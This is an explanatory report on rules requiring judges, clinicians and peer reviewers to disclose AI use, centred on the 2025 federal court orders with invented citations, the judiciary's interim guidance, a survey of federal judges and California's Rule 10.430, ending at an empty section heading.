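# Disclosure rules for AI-assisted reasoning by judges, clinicians and peer reviewers

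## What a disclosure rule is and what each profession owes

A disclosure rule requires anyone who used artificial intelligence (AI) in professional work to say so to someone the rule names. Courts, legislatures, medical boards, research funders, journals and conferences have been writing such rules since about 2023, though some have considered one and decided against it. Many of the rules concern generative AI, which produces text, images or audio in response to a prompt, and especially large language models (LLMs). These models produce text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. This report covers professionals whose own judgment others rely on: judges, clinicians, and the peer reviewers who assess research for journals, conferences and funders.

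Suppose a busy judge gives an LLM both sides' briefs on a motion and asks for a draft order. The draft denies the motion, and the judge edits it lightly and signs it. A doctor who suspects a strained muscle enters the patient's symptoms into an LLM, reads that a clot in the lung would also fit, and orders a scan. A peer reviewer uploads an unpublished manuscript, asks for its weaknesses, picks four of the nine the LLM lists, and writes them up for the editor. All three may have done good work, but the litigants, the patient and the editor see only the professional's name on the result and cannot tell how much of the judgment was the professional's own.

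### The five parts of a rule

A complete disclosure rule specifies what triggers disclosure, who receives it, what it must contain, how compliance is checked and what the sanction is for breaking the rule. Drafters often leave out one or more of these.

The trigger is the kind or amount of AI use that sets off the duty to disclose. A trigger is hard to draft well. Some American judges have ordered lawyers to disclose any "use of AI", but the major legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). A lawyer under such an order may therefore owe a disclosure without knowing it. A trigger can also depend on someone else's act. New Zealand's courts expect lawyers to disclose only when the court asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users,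 judicial officers and court staff*. For professional judgment, the hard cases, such as the reviewer's list of weaknesses, fall between correcting a decision's spelling and drafting the decision.

The recipient is the person or body the professional must tell, such as a litigant, a patient, an editor or the public. A single use of AI may have several possible recipients. For example, a peer reviewer could tell the editor but not the authors.

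A disclosure statement can range from "I used AI" to an account of which tool did which task and how much of its output survived. The evidence on what statements contain comes mostly from authors of papers. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, observe that publishers give authors little guidance on wording, and that the usual statement names a tool and accepts responsibility but omits how the author used it. They gave 31 authors a form that asked about AI use across research and writing. Statements written with the form were on average 127 characters longer and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. But a form can't recover what people have forgotten, and the same paper cites an experiment in which participants, a week after a writing task, often misremembered which ideas and sentences were theirs and which were the AI's. They did worst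 when they had mixed their own work with the AI's, roughly as a judge does when editing an AI draft.

Whoever enforces a disclosure rule usually has to take the professional's word. Now and then an error reveals AI use, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Otherwise an editor or organiser may use an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. Its most damaging mistake is the false positive, a human-written text flagged as AI-written. Even a low rate of false positives matters when most people have followed the rule. If, for example, AI wrote 10 of 1,000 reviews, and a detector caught nine of them but also flagged 2% of the human-written ones, it would flag about 29 reviews, about 20 of them wrongly. The publisher Karger, in *Rethinking Peer Review in the AI Era*, warns reviewers who suspect AI in a manuscript that detectors are not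 foolproof, and asks them to leave any investigation to the journal. Wording is also a poor guide to who did the thinking. A detector will probably miss the reviewer who took four weaknesses from an LLM and wrote them up in his own words, but it may flag a colleague who read the paper closely and then had an LLM smooth her English.

The sanction is the penalty for breaking the rule. It may be a complaint to a disciplinary body, exclusion from reviewing, or rejection of the reviewer's own paper, though some rules carry no sanction. Such rules can still have some effect, because some people will answer honestly when asked whether they used AI, as some medical journals now ask reviewers on a form.

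### Bans, checking duties and internal records

Policies with disclosure rules often include three other kinds of rule. A ban forbids the use of AI outright. The US National Institutes of Health, for instance, prohibits reviewers from using generative AI in grant reviews (The Embassy of Good Science, *Responsible use of AI in peer review*). A ban leaves no permitted use to disclose, though an institution may still ask reviewers to confirm that they complied. A duty to verify requires the professional to check the output, which they can do without telling anyone. A duty to keep an internal record requires the professional to note the use but not to send the note to anyone.

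*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, says that judges must check the accuracy of everything generative AI produces for them. They are not currently required to disclose its use, but the board considers it best practice to track that use in chambers because the state's supreme court has reserved the option of requiring disclosure later. A judge can therefore follow the guidance fully without litigants learning that AI was used. If disclosure is later required, judges could draw on records made at the time instead of relying on memory of who wrote which paragraph.

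### What judges already owe

Disclosure rules build on duties that are much older than LLMs. *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2002) sets out such duties for judges, and was drafted as an international standard by the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity, a body of senior judges from several countries. Under these principles, judges must decide cases on their own assessment of the facts and a conscientious understanding of the law, free of outside influence "from any quarter or for any reason". They must also be independent of fellow judges in decisions they have to make alone. Judges must generally also give reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and can appeal.

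Satterthwaite (2025), the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concludes in her report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that the right to an independent tribunal requires a human judge. She concedes that it is extremely hard to distinguish assisting a judge from interfering in the decision. A summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. She also cites UNESCO's concern that judges who receive a suggested outcome may begin to explain why they departed from it instead of why they decided as they did.

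Whether judges should tell the parties they used AI depends largely on what one thinks an LLM resembles. In 2023, West Virginia's judicial conduct body advised judges to think of AI as a law clerk. The judge must decide the outcome before the program may help with the draft. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) sets out this advice at length. The comparison counts against disclosure, since judges do not ordinarily tell litigants which paragraphs a clerk drafted. The guidelines in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* give a reason for disclosure, warning that a judge who takes information or analysis from an AI tool risks relying on material from outside the case that the parties had no chance to rebut. They connect a possible duty to disclose, where local rules impose one, with the ban on *ex parte* communication, which is private communication with a judge about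 a case without a party's knowledge. The clerk comparison seems adequate when the LLM only polishes prose, but much less so when the judge asks it what the law is or who should win, because the answer may rest on sources that neither the judge nor the parties have seen.

Rules on lawyers' court filings are a separate matter, although newspapers and even courts tend to confuse the two. In 2023, after two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required everyone filing in his court to certify that generative AI had drafted none of the document or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. He would strike filings from lawyers who omitted the certificate. By Browning's account, more than sixty judges followed with orders of some kind. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate but dropped it on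 the ground that lawyers already answer for the accuracy of what they file. That reasoning is sound for lawyers, because their arguments must be honest and supportable but need not be their own ideas, and an opponent with every motive to find mistakes will read them. A judge's order, however, binds the parties until a court sets it aside, and the two federal judges who issued faulty orders in 2025 had to withdraw them. Judges must also reach their decisions themselves, and accurate citations do not prove that they did.

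### What clinicians already owe

A clinician owes the patient treatment that meets the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field would do. The clinician also owes the patient enough information to accept or refuse the treatment. This second duty is called informed consent. In the version Michelle Mello and her colleagues use, it covers whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service, though some American states ask instead what a reasonable physician would disclose. A doctor can meet one duty and breach the other, either by treating a patient skilfully without consent or by obtaining consent to poor treatment.

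Doctors have long used clinical decision support, software that offers a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment suggestion, and have mostly not told patients about it. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes Mello's group as saying that doctors do not usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or rule-based risk scores with patients, although these tools affect treatment. The group asks whether AI tools should be treated the same way, given evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI was involved. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that case law is limited and that current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though there are exceptions.

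Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues against the standard view among philosophers, which favours disclosure. He identifies four arguments for telling patients: that the systems carry risks, that patients have a right to refuse them, that the information is material to the patient's decision, and that silence undermines the patient's autonomy. He replies to the first that a tool too unreliable to use without telling patients should have a very narrow role or none, and that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who should have dealt with it. He adds that requiring doctors to warn patients about biased software applies a double standard, because nobody expects them to warn patients about their own unconscious biases. Defenders of the right to refuse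 derive it from a right to act on rational concerns about the future of medicine. Hatherley objects that patients would then have a right to refuse every practice that raised such concerns for them.

The reply about risk is a good one for the decision-support tools Hatherley has in mind, whose parameters the developer froze before a regulator assessed them. It is weaker for the doctor in the opening example, who consulted a general-purpose chatbot that perhaps no hospital had tested for that use. The argument from materiality needs a separate answer, because it depends on what patients would weigh in deciding and applies even to a tool that works well.

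### What reviewers already owe

Reviewers have the most explicit duties of the three professions. The Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* calls a submitted manuscript a privileged communication, and reviewers may not share it outside the review without the editor's approval. *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), adds the instruction "Prepare the report by yourself". Reviewers who want help, even from a student in the same laboratory, must first get the journal's permission and then give the helper's name.

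COPE thus had a disclosure rule for human helpers years before ChatGPT. It was unclear whether the rule covered software, because the text refers to involving "another person". With software, the rule's two concerns, confidentiality and who does the assessing, can also arise separately. Uploading a manuscript to a public chatbot may breach confidentiality however the reviewer uses the answer. A model that runs entirely on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the manuscript to anyone, but it can do just as much of the assessing.

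### What a rule can be for

A disclosure rule may help hold professionals accountable, keep their judgment independent, protect confidentiality, give the affected person a choice, or catch errors. Policies tend to group several of these aims under the word "transparency", but a rule that serves one may do nothing for another.

Confidentiality most clearly shows the limits of disclosing AI use afterwards. If a reviewer uploads a manuscript to an AI tool and then tells the editor, the editor can perhaps warn the authors, but the text has already left the reviewer's hands. Only a ban or a requirement to ask permission before uploading protects the manuscript.

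Whether disclosure gives someone a choice also depends on when it happens and whether there is an alternative. A patient who hears about the chatbot before the scan can ask for a second opinion. By contrast, Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes automated warnings in the hospital's record system that flag patients at high risk of sepsis. Patients and clinicians typically cannot opt out of these warnings. A litigant cannot choose another judge either, and disclosure usually offers at most a ground for objection or appeal.

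A disclosure can catch errors only if it reaches someone able to find them. An opposing lawyer who learns that an LLM drafted an order can look up every case in it within a day, but few patients could check a suggested diagnosis. A rule could instead require the professional to check the output, though Satterthwaite calls verification a myth in some settings. A judge cannot look inside an opaque system to see whether flawed data shaped its answer, and redoing all of the tool's work by hand would take up the time it was supposed to save.

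Disclosure does the least to protect independence of judgment. A judge who discloses using an LLM may sincerely say that the decision was her own and still be wrong, because people largely don't notice their own automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion uncritically. A disclosure rule may discourage the heaviest reliance, since few judges would want to announce that a chatbot had decided the case, but the judge's statement is weak evidence that she decided it herself.

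The timing of disclosure matters less for accountability, because a statement made afterwards can still help a court, a medical board or an editor establish what happened and who should answer for it. The danger is that disclosure replaces care. Hatherley fears that doctors and hospitals will use it to deflect blame, telling a patient harmed by a badly chosen tool that she knew about the tool and went ahead. Nothing in the standard of care supports that defence, since a doctor who has told the patient about the software must still use it competently.

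## United States federal courts

No nationwide rule requires US federal judges to disclose that AI helped with an order, and the only national guidance is to consider whether to do so. The question became public in the summer of 2025, when two federal trial judges issued orders containing invented quotations and other false statements. Neither judge said that AI was involved until more than three months later.

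### The two faulty orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities suit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of mistakes in it. Grassley (2025), the Iowa senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set out the mistakes in a letter asking Neals to explain them. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody alleged they had made, and it attributed quotations to earlier decisions that do not contain them. It also said courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed, a serious mistake in a ruling on dismissal. On 23 July Neals ordered the clerk of court to remove the opinion from the docket, the public record of the case, because it had been "entered in error". He issued a new one on 19 August.

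On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing a new law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Such an order keeps things as they are for a short time until a court can hear both sides. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the order's errors. It named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants who had not been sued. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that are not in the law. It also asserted without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law, and cited sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

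Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. Wingate replaced the order the next day with a corrected version that carried the original date. When the state asked him to put the first version back on the docket as a superseded order, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

In both cases the lawyers caught the errors because they knew their own side's facts. CorMedix knew what it had told investors, and Mississippi knew its own statute and who was suing it. Neither could tell what had caused the errors. On 28 July the newspaper Mississippi Today raised the possibility of AI and questioned whether some of the cases Wingate cited existed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) excerpted the report.

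### What the judges told the Senate

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October. He asked which AI tools anyone in chambers had used and how, whether anyone had entered confidential material, who had reviewed the drafts, and why the originals had disappeared from the docket. The judges replied two weeks later through Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion "without authorization, without disclosure", and against a chambers policy he had given staff only orally. The intern's law school had its own ban and contacted him about the breach. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. Both judges denied that any confidential material had been entered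 into the tool. They blamed human error and said that chambers had docketed an early draft before the usual review and citation checking. The letters share several nearly identical sentences, so they may not be wholly independent accounts.

An unreviewed draft plausibly explains the CorMedix opinion. That explanation is less convincing for the Mississippi order, because the corrected version still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Wingate replaced the first order only a day after the state complained, but he had the state's list of errors and good reason to check. Either the corrected order was also issued without review, or the reviewer missed a citation that would have taken a minute to check.

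Both judges disciplined or otherwise dealt with the person responsible, though neither said how, and both changed their procedures. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. The ban's limits are unclear because he distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in, and some of those tools write answers in prose much as a chatbot does. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins* as nonexistent, but would not by itself have exposed the invented plaintiffs.

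Neither judge promised in his letter to tell litigants about future use of AI. Grassley had complained that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the old one. Neals corrected him by pointing to a footnote in which the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. Neals offered the footnote as evidence of candour, and it was accurate, but it did not disclose that ChatGPT had supplied some of the research.

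A stricter rule might not have helped at first because, by Neals's account, the intern had not told him either. Judges can disclose only the AI use they know about, so in a busy chambers staff have to tell the judge first. A rule that covers only what judges tell litigants would miss the staff who often write the first draft.

### The interim guidance

On 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges had withdrawn their orders, the judiciary circulated interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff. A task force that Conrad had set up earlier that year wrote the guidance, so it was probably not a response to the two cases. His letter to Grassley (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025) describes the guidance's contents.

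The guidance permits judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools. It warns against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and advises extreme caution when using AI on novel legal questions. Users should independently verify everything a tool produces. Both the users and those who approve the use remain accountable for the work. The guidance also encourages individual courts to define the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

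Conrad writes that users should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure fits with their other obligations, including local rules, confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary". Some of these considerations could be reasons not to disclose. Conrad advises users only to consider disclosure, so a judge who did so briefly and decided to tell nobody would have followed the guidance. The guidance omits all five parts of a disclosure rule: the trigger, recipient, required content, check and sanction.

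By its own terms, the guidance is a temporary guidepost while the judiciary develops something more permanent. Neals wrote in October 2025 that his written ban would stand until formal, universal policies arrived. More than a year later, no such policy appears to have replaced the interim text. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the country's 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. The state courts of California and New York, by contrast, have adopted policies that cover their own judges.

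The federal judiciary has put more formal effort into parties' use of AI than into its use in chambers. By the time of Conrad's letter, it had published a proposed rule of evidence, Rule 707, on machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness, and was considering another on deepfakes. But according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project amid worries about the burden on litigators and how hard it is to define AI. A rule for chambers would face the same problem of definition.

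### How federal judges use AI

The best evidence on how often a disclosure rule would apply is a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). They listed 1,738 serving federal judges, drew a random sample of 502 spread proportionally across bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and emailed them a five-minute survey in December 2025. Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3%) replied.

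Just over 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Most did so only occasionally: 22.4% used one daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The AI features in Westlaw were the most popular, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Only three judges had used Perplexity.

| Task | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
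| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Editing documents not filed in cases | 4.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

By these figures, a rule triggered only when AI drafts an order would cover just two of the judges themselves (1.8%), while a rule that covered legal research would reach nearly a third. Research is where an invented case is likely to enter an opinion. The narrower rule would have missed the CorMedix opinion, at least as Neals describes it, because the intern in New Jersey was doing research.

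Some of the answers suggest that a duty to disclose any "use of AI" would work badly. On the question about tasks, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had just reported using at least one AI tool, including three who did so weekly. These fifteen were about a fifth of all the judges who had reported any use. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the mismatch to oversight or to how rarely these judges use AI. Another judge asked whether text prediction counted. One did not use AI but had a spouse who used it and passed on the research.

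Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 39.8% said others in chambers used it for legal research. Several did not know whether their staff used it. The researchers think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it, which seems right given what happened to Neals. In their chambers, 7.4% of judges permitted and encouraged AI use, 25.9% permitted it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, 20.4% banned it and 24.1% had no official policy. Fewer than four in ten recalled court administrators offering training, though nearly three-quarters of those had attended. None of the survey's eight headline findings concerns disclosure.

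The low response rate limits these findings. With 112 replies, chance alone could move a figure near 50% by about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not answer are a bigger problem. If none of them used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but random sampling cannot narrow the range because the judges chose whether to reply. The survey also went out six weeks after the two judges' letters, when admitting to AI use may have felt risky. Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reported the result as a fact about federal judges in general, which the data do not support.

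Only six appeals judges replied. The researchers excluded district and appeals judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which many still hear cases. Arrington describes Wingate as a senior judge, which would have made him ineligible.

The figures are also a year old, and use has probably grown. By March 2026 federal judges were trying generative AI on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge in Florida had used it during a hearing to research a point that came up.

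### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the Mississippi law while the case continued, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. At oral argument, one judge asked how the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case.

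*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, pointed to fabricated parties, facts and quotations in the first restraining order, a nonexistent case in the corrected version, and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Smith called these "extraordinarily grave errors" and the proceedings a "botch job". He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but he gave the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to approach the question. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined him. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and reassigns it, so only Smith and Engelhardt endorsed the harsher passages.

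The panel does not seem to have made its own finding about AI. Robinson reports that it relied on Wingate's explanation that the errors arose after a clerk used Perplexity on an early draft. Smith alluded to this when he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* goes further and describes the panel as holding that careless use of AI led to the faulty orders. The panel had little reason to investigate the use of AI, since Wingate had already admitted it. A judge could also misread precedent in these ways without using AI.

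Disclosure of AI use seems to have played no part in the result. Neither Robinson nor Arrington reports any holding that Wingate should have told the parties about Perplexity. The missing order troubled the panel. Smith wrote in a footnote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion, because Wingate had removed it from public view. Wingate had defended the removal by saying that people without lawyers might cite a flawed draft and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. A notice on the front page would have dealt with that risk and left the record intact. A judge should do at least that after any serious error, whether AI or a clerk made it.

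The Fifth Circuit has two tests for reassigning a case to another judge, and Arrington reports that the panel found both met. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the judge could put aside views it has rejected, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work reassignment would waste. Under the other, it considers whether an informed observer might question the judge's impartiality. Both tests concern how the case will be handled from then on. A judge who never used AI could be removed from a case under either test, but using AI to draft an accurate and fair order would not be grounds for removal.

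Earlier, in February 2026, another panel of the same court reviewed a ruling by a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI on a case about Texas election law. Judge Edith Jones, in an opinion that Engelhardt also joined, acknowledged that the panel did not know whether that case was the one under review. But she warned against letting "the public perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

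The comment had no legal consequence. But a trial judge in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi who is deciding whether to disclose AI use, as the interim guidance suggests, now knows that an appeals court may criticise disclosure even when nobody has shown that the AI caused an error. A judge who says nothing runs no similar risk unless the order turns out to contain mistakes. Researchers have begun to test by experiment whether the public does think less of judges who disclose.

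### Should judges meet the standard they set for lawyers?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* prints in full a Senate floor speech in which Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard of candour and accuracy than they demand of lawyers, because their rulings bind people. He said a judge who signs an order cannot blame an intern for its errors, just as a lawyer cannot blame a junior colleague for a bad brief. He praised John Cronan, a federal judge in New York who now requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they have personally checked the filing. He said other judges should consider similar rules and hold themselves to the same standard.

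In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for having AI write much or all of a brief without checking it (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief*, 2026). In its opinion, the court cited a database of 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed invented material, and saw no sign of the problem easing (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Eight months later the same court dealt with fabrications in a judge's orders but, as Robinson notes, imposed no sanction.

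Equal treatment is a strong argument for requiring accuracy from every judge, however, but it supports disclosure only by judges who require it of lawyers. A judge such as Cronan, who makes lawyers disclose their use of AI, would owe litigants the same. Neals and Wingate told the Senate that they have no rules on litigants' use of AI, so equality in their courtrooms would require everyone's documents to be accurate but would not require anyone to disclose AI use. Requiring all federal judges to disclose needs a further justification, such as the parties' right to answer material from outside the case.

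The main reply to Grassley is that judges must be free to think in private. A judge may try out an argument on a clerk and then abandon it, and would be less willing to do so if the losing side could later read the notes. American law has long protected this privacy. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court took it as settled that nobody may question a judge about the mental process behind a decision. Another concern is judicial independence, since a senator who disliked a ruling could use questions about AI to put pressure on the judge who made it. Grassley asked about the drafting and review of particular orders while both lawsuits were still open.

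This reply is persuasive against a duty to hand over prompts and drafts, which would expose half-formed views. It is much weaker against a duty to state that chambers used a named tool for legal research and then checked every citation, because that statement does not reveal how the judge weighed the arguments. The privacy argument also assumes that there was judicial reasoning to protect. If an intern took a passage from a chatbot and nobody reviewed it, the passage records no deliberation by the judge.

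Judges could also rely on the comparison between AI and a law clerk, although a clerk owes duties of confidentiality and honesty, and the judge can ask how the clerk found a case. One clerk in the survey, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written herself, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

### What can happen to a judge

No national rule requires judges to disclose AI use, so a judge who doesn't disclose it breaches no specific duty. Older remedies for bad orders and misconduct still apply, but they depend on someone first noticing an error.

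Appeal, the most familiar of them, is slow. Fifteen months passed between Wingate's restraining order and the Fifth Circuit's decision. Temporary restraining orders usually cannot be appealed, and the appeal was possible because he later issued an injunction, which a party can challenge immediately. A refusal to dismiss a case usually cannot be appealed immediately either, so the CorMedix defendants would probably have had to wait for the end of their case if Neals had not withdrawn his opinion. An appeals court also corrects only errors that could have affected the result, so it would have nothing to correct if a judge's use of AI left no visible error.

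Reassignment to another judge happens through an appeal and is even rarer. The Fifth Circuit calls it an extraordinary power. It removes a judge in whom one side has lost confidence, but the parties must start again with someone new. It also embarrasses the judge publicly, though it doesn't affect the judge's salary, tenure or other cases.

A misconduct complaint is the remedy aimed at the judge personally. Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone may file one, and other judges decide it. They can censure a colleague or temporarily stop assigning new cases, but they must reject complaints that merely attack the merits of a ruling, and they cannot remove a judge with life tenure. Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill*, which quotes no AI case, concerns the long suspension of Judge Pauline Newman, which lawyers say has exposed gaps in the Act.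 No complaint over a federal judge's use of AI seems to have become public. A complaint about undisclosed AI use alone would have to show that failing to disclose it was misconduct, and the interim guidance would help the judge's defence because it leaves the choice of whether to disclose open. Hiding a faulty order or lying about its origin would be easier to present as misconduct.

A congressional inquiry got the quickest results. Wingate had declined to explain his errors to the state of Mississippi, a party to the case, but he explained them to a senator within about two weeks of being asked. Without those letters, the public might still not know which tools were involved. Yet such an inquiry depends on a senator's interest, and the two orders that attracted it had made national news. Congress also has few ways to enforce such an inquiry short of new legislation or impeachment. Grassley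 warned in his speech that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem.

He also pointed out that both sets of errors came to light in cases with well-resourced lawyers. Someone without a lawyer might not have known that a quotation in the order was false, or how to ask a judge to withdraw the order. A note about AI use would help such a person only a little unless they also had a realistic way to get someone else to check the order.

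## California and New York courts

California and New York have adopted binding rules on how their courts use AI, but neither state requires judges to tell litigants that AI helped with a decision. California requires a label only on work that AI produced entirely, and it exempts judges' decisions from that requirement. New York controls which AI tools judges and staff may use but has no disclosure rule for either group.

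### California's Rule 10.430

California's chief justice, Patricia Guerrero, set up a task force on generative AI in May 2024. In February 2025 the task force announced a model policy that courts could adopt or adapt. By then 38 of the state's courts were using generative AI or planning to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). On 18 July 2025 the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted Rule 10.430, whose text appears in the council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025).

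The rule applies to the trial courts, the Courts of Appeal and the California Supreme Court. Any court that did not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The task force first drafted this requirement only for courts that permitted AI, but broadened it after a San Francisco judge pointed out that it would not cover courts that had neither permitted nor prohibited AI. Each policy must cover all use of generative AI by court staff, including contractors and volunteers. It must also cover use by judges, but only for tasks "outside their adjudicative role", such as writing a speech.

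A policy must forbid users from entering nonpublic information, such as a witness's address, into a public AI system. A system counts as public if anyone outside the court can see what users enter or use it to train AI. Users must take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors in whatever they use. The policy must also ban the use of AI for unlawful discrimination and require reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content.

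Users must disclose AI use only if "the final version of a written, visual, or audio work" that the court provides to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". Their label, watermark or statement must name the system and describe how they used it. The rule does not mention the parties to a case, so a document that goes only to them, such as a confidential mediation summary, seems to need no label even if AI wrote all of it.

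Judges' work on cases falls under a separate standard, Standard 10.80, which the council adopted on the same day. It largely repeats the duties on confidentiality, accuracy and bias, but uses "should" instead of "must" because California's standards are recommendations. A judge who uses generative AI to create content for the public "should consider whether to disclose" that use, which is much the same as the advice to federal judges. The task force declined a request to define "adjudicative role" because it thought judges were best placed to decide which of their tasks are adjudicative.

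Six commenters asked for a complete ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions. The task force replied that the state's code of judicial ethics probably already prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions, and that the Supreme Court's ethics committees should give guidance. It was less sure about judges who use AI to research or outline legal arguments. Disclosure would matter most for these uses, since they may well be permissible and can still shape a decision.

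### Why "substantial" became "entirely"

The Judicial Council of California's *Model Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* had set a lower threshold, requiring disclosure whenever AI outputs made up a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. The draft rule that the task force circulated in March 2025, in the Judicial Council's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), kept that threshold. Twelve of the nineteen commenters suggested changes to the disclosure provisions. Several wanted staff to disclose any use, including AI drafts that were left out of the final work. Others wanted to make disclosure optional, and one trial court warned that disclosure might add work "without meaningfully enhancing public trust or accountability". Many asked what "substantial" meant, and one asked whether it referred to a percentage of the text or to an important part of it, however short.

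The task force answered in a June 2025 report, which the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) reproduces. It thought it was too early to define "substantial" while courts were only beginning to find uses for AI. It also feared that a label would lead readers to think the work was unreliable or that no human had been involved, even with an explanation on the label to the contrary. It gave the example of a staff attorney who does research with an AI tool from a trusted legal publisher, which might be no riskier than using the publisher's older search tool.

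The example is a good reason not to require disclosure of research or grammar-checking, but not a reason to exempt a clerk who has an LLM write nine-tenths of a public document. The task force could have exempted research and editing by name and still required disclosure of drafting. "Entirely" is at least easier to apply, and it fits a case the task force particularly wanted to cover, a chatbot on a court's website whose answers go to the public without anyone reading them first.

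The duty to check for accuracy makes disclosure unlikely for most other documents. The task force explained that disclosure is meant for content that no person has "created or edited". A clerk who corrects a wrong filing deadline on an AI-written web page has edited the page, so it no longer needs a label. A label is required only if nobody read the text, or if someone read it and found nothing to change.

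### An order with one rewritten paragraph

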